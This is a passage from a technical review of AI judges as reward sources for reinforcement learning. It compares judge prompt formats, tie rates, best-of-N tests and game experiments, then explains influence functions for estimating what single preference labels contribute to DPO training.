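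They also counted ties, because GRPO learns nothing from responses with equal rewards. The tie rate is the share of response pairs within a group that have the same reward. If six of eight responses score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, a rate of 53.6%. A group is uniform only if all eight rewards are equal.

| Change from the default | Judge | Judge's accuracy | Tied rewards | Trained policy scored higher |
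|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 0 to 10 | 3B | Higher in 3 of 4 settings | Fewer in 4 of 4 | 3 of 8 tests |
| Ratings from 0 to 10 | 20B | Lower in 4 of 4 | Fewer in 4 of 4 | 7 of 8 |
| Verdict before critique | Both | Best of three formats in 5 of 8 | More in 6 of 8 | 12 of 16 |
| Whole rubric in one call | Both | Lower in 7 of 8 | More in 7 of 8 | 6 of 16 |

The clearest evidence that more accurate feedback does not always train better policies comes from comparing ratings with true-or-false verdicts. With the 20B judge, ratings were less accurate than verdicts in every setting, yet they trained better policies in seven of eight tests. The 3B judge's ratings were usually more accurate than its verdicts but usually trained worse policies. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains from ratings to their finer scale, which separates responses that a true-or-false verdict treats as equal.

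The accuracy figures for ratings and true-or-false verdicts aren't quite comparable. A rating of 7 when the reference is 8 counts as 90% correct, whereas a true-or-false verdict is either right or wrong. The two formats could therefore differ in measured accuracy even if the judge evaluated the responses equally well in both.

Tie rates don't predict the outcome well either. When GPT-OSS-20B judged Qwen3-1.7B's medical answers without a critique, the tie rate rose from 34.8% to 69.4%, and uniform groups rose from 6.2% to 38.8%. The trained policy still scored 26.2 on HealthBench and 32.3 on RaR-Medicine, compared with 26.1 and 32.1 with the default. When the 3B judge marked the whole rubric in one call in science, uniform groups rose from 2.6% to 33.8% for Qwen3-1.7B, but its scores fell by only 1.1 and 2.2 points. Losing a third of the groups apparently does little harm if the remaining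 groups still rank the responses properly.

Prompting the judge to give its verdict before its critique produced the most consistent benefit, especially with the small judge. Averaged over the four test sets, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 27.0 with the default 3B judge, 28.9 with the default 20B judge, and 29.7 with the verdict-first 3B judge. Qwen3-1.7B also scored 0.6 points higher with the verdict-first 3B judge than with the default 20B judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a weak judge writes a mistaken critique first, the critique then influences its verdict.

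Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Ratings won 10 of 16 comparisons overall, but a protocol with no effect would win at least that many about 23% of the time. It would win at least seven of eight about 3.5% of the time, and more often in practice because each trained policy appears in two of the tests. The grader also belongs to the same family as the 20B judge and supplied one of the three reference verdicts. The experiment compares protocols only with each other, so it doesn't measure how much any of them adds over random scores.

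Another check used a larger policy, Qwen2.5-7B, with its own base model as the judge. Ratings and verdict-first prompts each won three of four tests, and marking the rubric in one call won two.

There is a cheaper test of usefulness that involves no training. The policy writes $N$ responses to each question, the judge picks one, and an independent grader scores the choice. With frozen policies, the chosen response beat a single ordinary response in all 32 settings that Zhang and colleagues tried. The average gain grew from 7.8 points with four responses to 17.2 with 40. Dividing the gain by the best possible one gives a convenient measure:

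$$\frac{\text{judge's choice}-\text{average response}}{\text{best response}-\text{average response}}$$

Unlike agreement rates, this measure tests the judge on the policy's own responses and gives more credit for spotting large differences. But it rewards a judge for finding one good response, while GRPO also uses the ranking of the rest. Success in one use also doesn't always carry over to another. When the same judges scored unfinished answers and the policy continued only the most promising, Llama 3.1 8B's science score fell from 55.1 to as low as 40.5.

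### Accurate scores and no improvement

In *S³Gym*, Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026) looked for a link between judging and improvement in seven text games, including Minesweeper, Snake and Tetris. Seven language models played practice games and scored each of their moves without seeing the true reward. The prompt for later games then included the histories of these games or summaries of them. After every three practice games, each model played three stricter test games.

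The researchers compared the model's score with the true reward for 116,117 moves, counting the two as agreeing when both were positive or neither was. Agreement ranged from 49.6% in the chess game to 88.1% in Plants vs Zombies. Some of the high figures are less impressive than they look, because most moves earn no reward and a model can agree by scoring them zero.

They then correlated agreement in each block of practice games with the change in test score that followed. The correlation was −0.010 over all games and between −0.048 and 0.071 in individual games. It was −0.018 for a measure of how well the size of the scores matched the true rewards. So when a model judged its moves more accurately than usual, it didn't improve more afterward.

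This evidence is weaker than it first appears. A score from three test games is noisy, and the difference between two such scores is noisier still, which pushes the measured correlation towards zero even if there is a real one. The models also learned by reading their history, with no change to their weights. A model can identify a bad move without being able to find a better one, whereas GRPO at least makes the bad move less likely.

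Shi and colleagues trained one model, Qwen3-8B, on its own judged games. Its score rose from 0 to as high as 30 in the game Trust Evolution, but fell from 23 to 6 in Plants vs Zombies and stayed there. The seven other models had judged their moves much more accurately in Plants vs Zombies than in Trust Evolution, so their accuracy did not predict where training would help Qwen3-8B, though Qwen3-8B may have judged differently.

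### The effect of a single label

The methods discussed so far all measure a judge or a whole set of labels, while data attribution estimates what individual labels contributed. The direct way to do this is to remove one preference pair, or reverse its label, then retrain the model and compare the results. Testing Geng and colleagues' 264,806 pairs this way would take one extra training run per pair.

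Influence functions, a technique from statistics, approximate the answer without retraining. Suppose training has reached the weights that minimise the average loss over $N$ pairs. Let $m$ be the DPO margin of one pair, chosen over rejected, $\nabla m$ its gradient, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Removing the pair, or reversing its label, then shifts the weights by about

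$$\Delta\theta_{\text{remove}}\approx-\frac{\sigma(-m)}{N}\,H^{-1}\nabla m,\qquad \Delta\theta_{\text{reverse}}\approx-\frac{1}{N}\,H^{-1}\nabla m$$

Multiplying the shift by the gradient of a test measure, such as the loss on a set of human-labelled pairs, estimates the effect on that measure.

The two formulas differ only by the factor $\sigma(-m)$. If the policy favors neither text in a pair, $m=0$ and reversing the label has twice the effect of removing the pair. If $m=2$, reversal has more than eight times the effect. A pair that the policy already ranks confidently therefore looks unimportant when removed, even though a wrong label on it would do substantial harm. Removing a pair also removes its two texts, so reversal is the better way to estimate the effect of the judge's verdict.

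The approximation is close in a small example. Suppose AI judges give 100 labels comparing the same two responses, 80 of the labels favour response A, and the policy can learn only the margin between the two. Training converges to a margin of $\log(80/20)=1.386$. The formulas predict that removing one of the 80 labels lowers the margin by 0.0125 (the true figure is 0.0126) and that reversing it lowers the margin by 0.0625 (the true figure is 0.0614).

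Adding up many such estimates is less accurate. Replacing all the labels with an even split would lower the margin by 1.386, to zero. This takes 30 reversals, for which the formula predicts a fall of 1.875, about 35% too much, because each reversal changes the effect of the next. Even in a model with one weight, a sum of influence estimates can't replace a random-label control.

The size of language models adds further problems. An 8B policy's $H$ would have 64 billion billion entries, so any practical method has to simplify it heavily. Computing a gradient for every pair takes roughly as much compute as one more pass over the training data, which is much less than retraining. But at two bytes per weight, the gradients for 264,806 pairs would fill about four million gigabytes, unless the developers compress each one to a few thousand numbers and lose some accuracy.

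The formulas also assume that training has reached a minimum, but DPO recipes often stop training early on purpose. Another approach avoids this assumption by adding up how far each pair's update moved the test measure at each step of training, but it needs several saved checkpoints. Both approaches need a differentiable test measure, usually a loss, and a lower DPO loss doesn't always mean better responses.

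Nobody can check an estimate of one label's contribution by retraining, because the effect is far smaller than the noise between runs. The source-labelled run of Geng and colleagues gained 6.2 points, or about 0.00002 points per pair if the pairs contributed equally. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of half a point, bringing the standard error down to the size of the effect would take nearly two billion runs, half with the pair and half without.

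The contribution of a group of labels is easier to measure. A tenth of those pairs might contribute 0.6 points, and 25 runs would estimate that with a standard error of 0.2. It therefore makes sense to rank the labels by attribution, remove or reverse the group ranked most helpful, retrain, and then repeat this with a random group of equal size. If the ranking is accurate, the policy's performance should fall more with the top-ranked group than with the random one.

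The experiment in which GPT-4o relabelled the Qwen pairs would suit such a check, because Geng and colleagues have already trained a policy on each set of labels. The two sets differ on about 52,000 pairs. Influence estimates for those reversals should roughly reproduce the measured differences between the policies, including the higher TruthfulQA score and lower MATH score of the policy trained on GPT-4o's labels. If they did, the estimates could also suggest which kinds of disagreement between the labels caused each difference, which the two training runs can't show.

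Without that kind of check, plausible estimates of credit can be uninformative. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 audit of agents doing household tasks in a text simulation, which replayed the tasks to find which steps had mattered. A judge's scores, the agent's confidence and a measure based on its output probabilities all identified those steps no better than chance.
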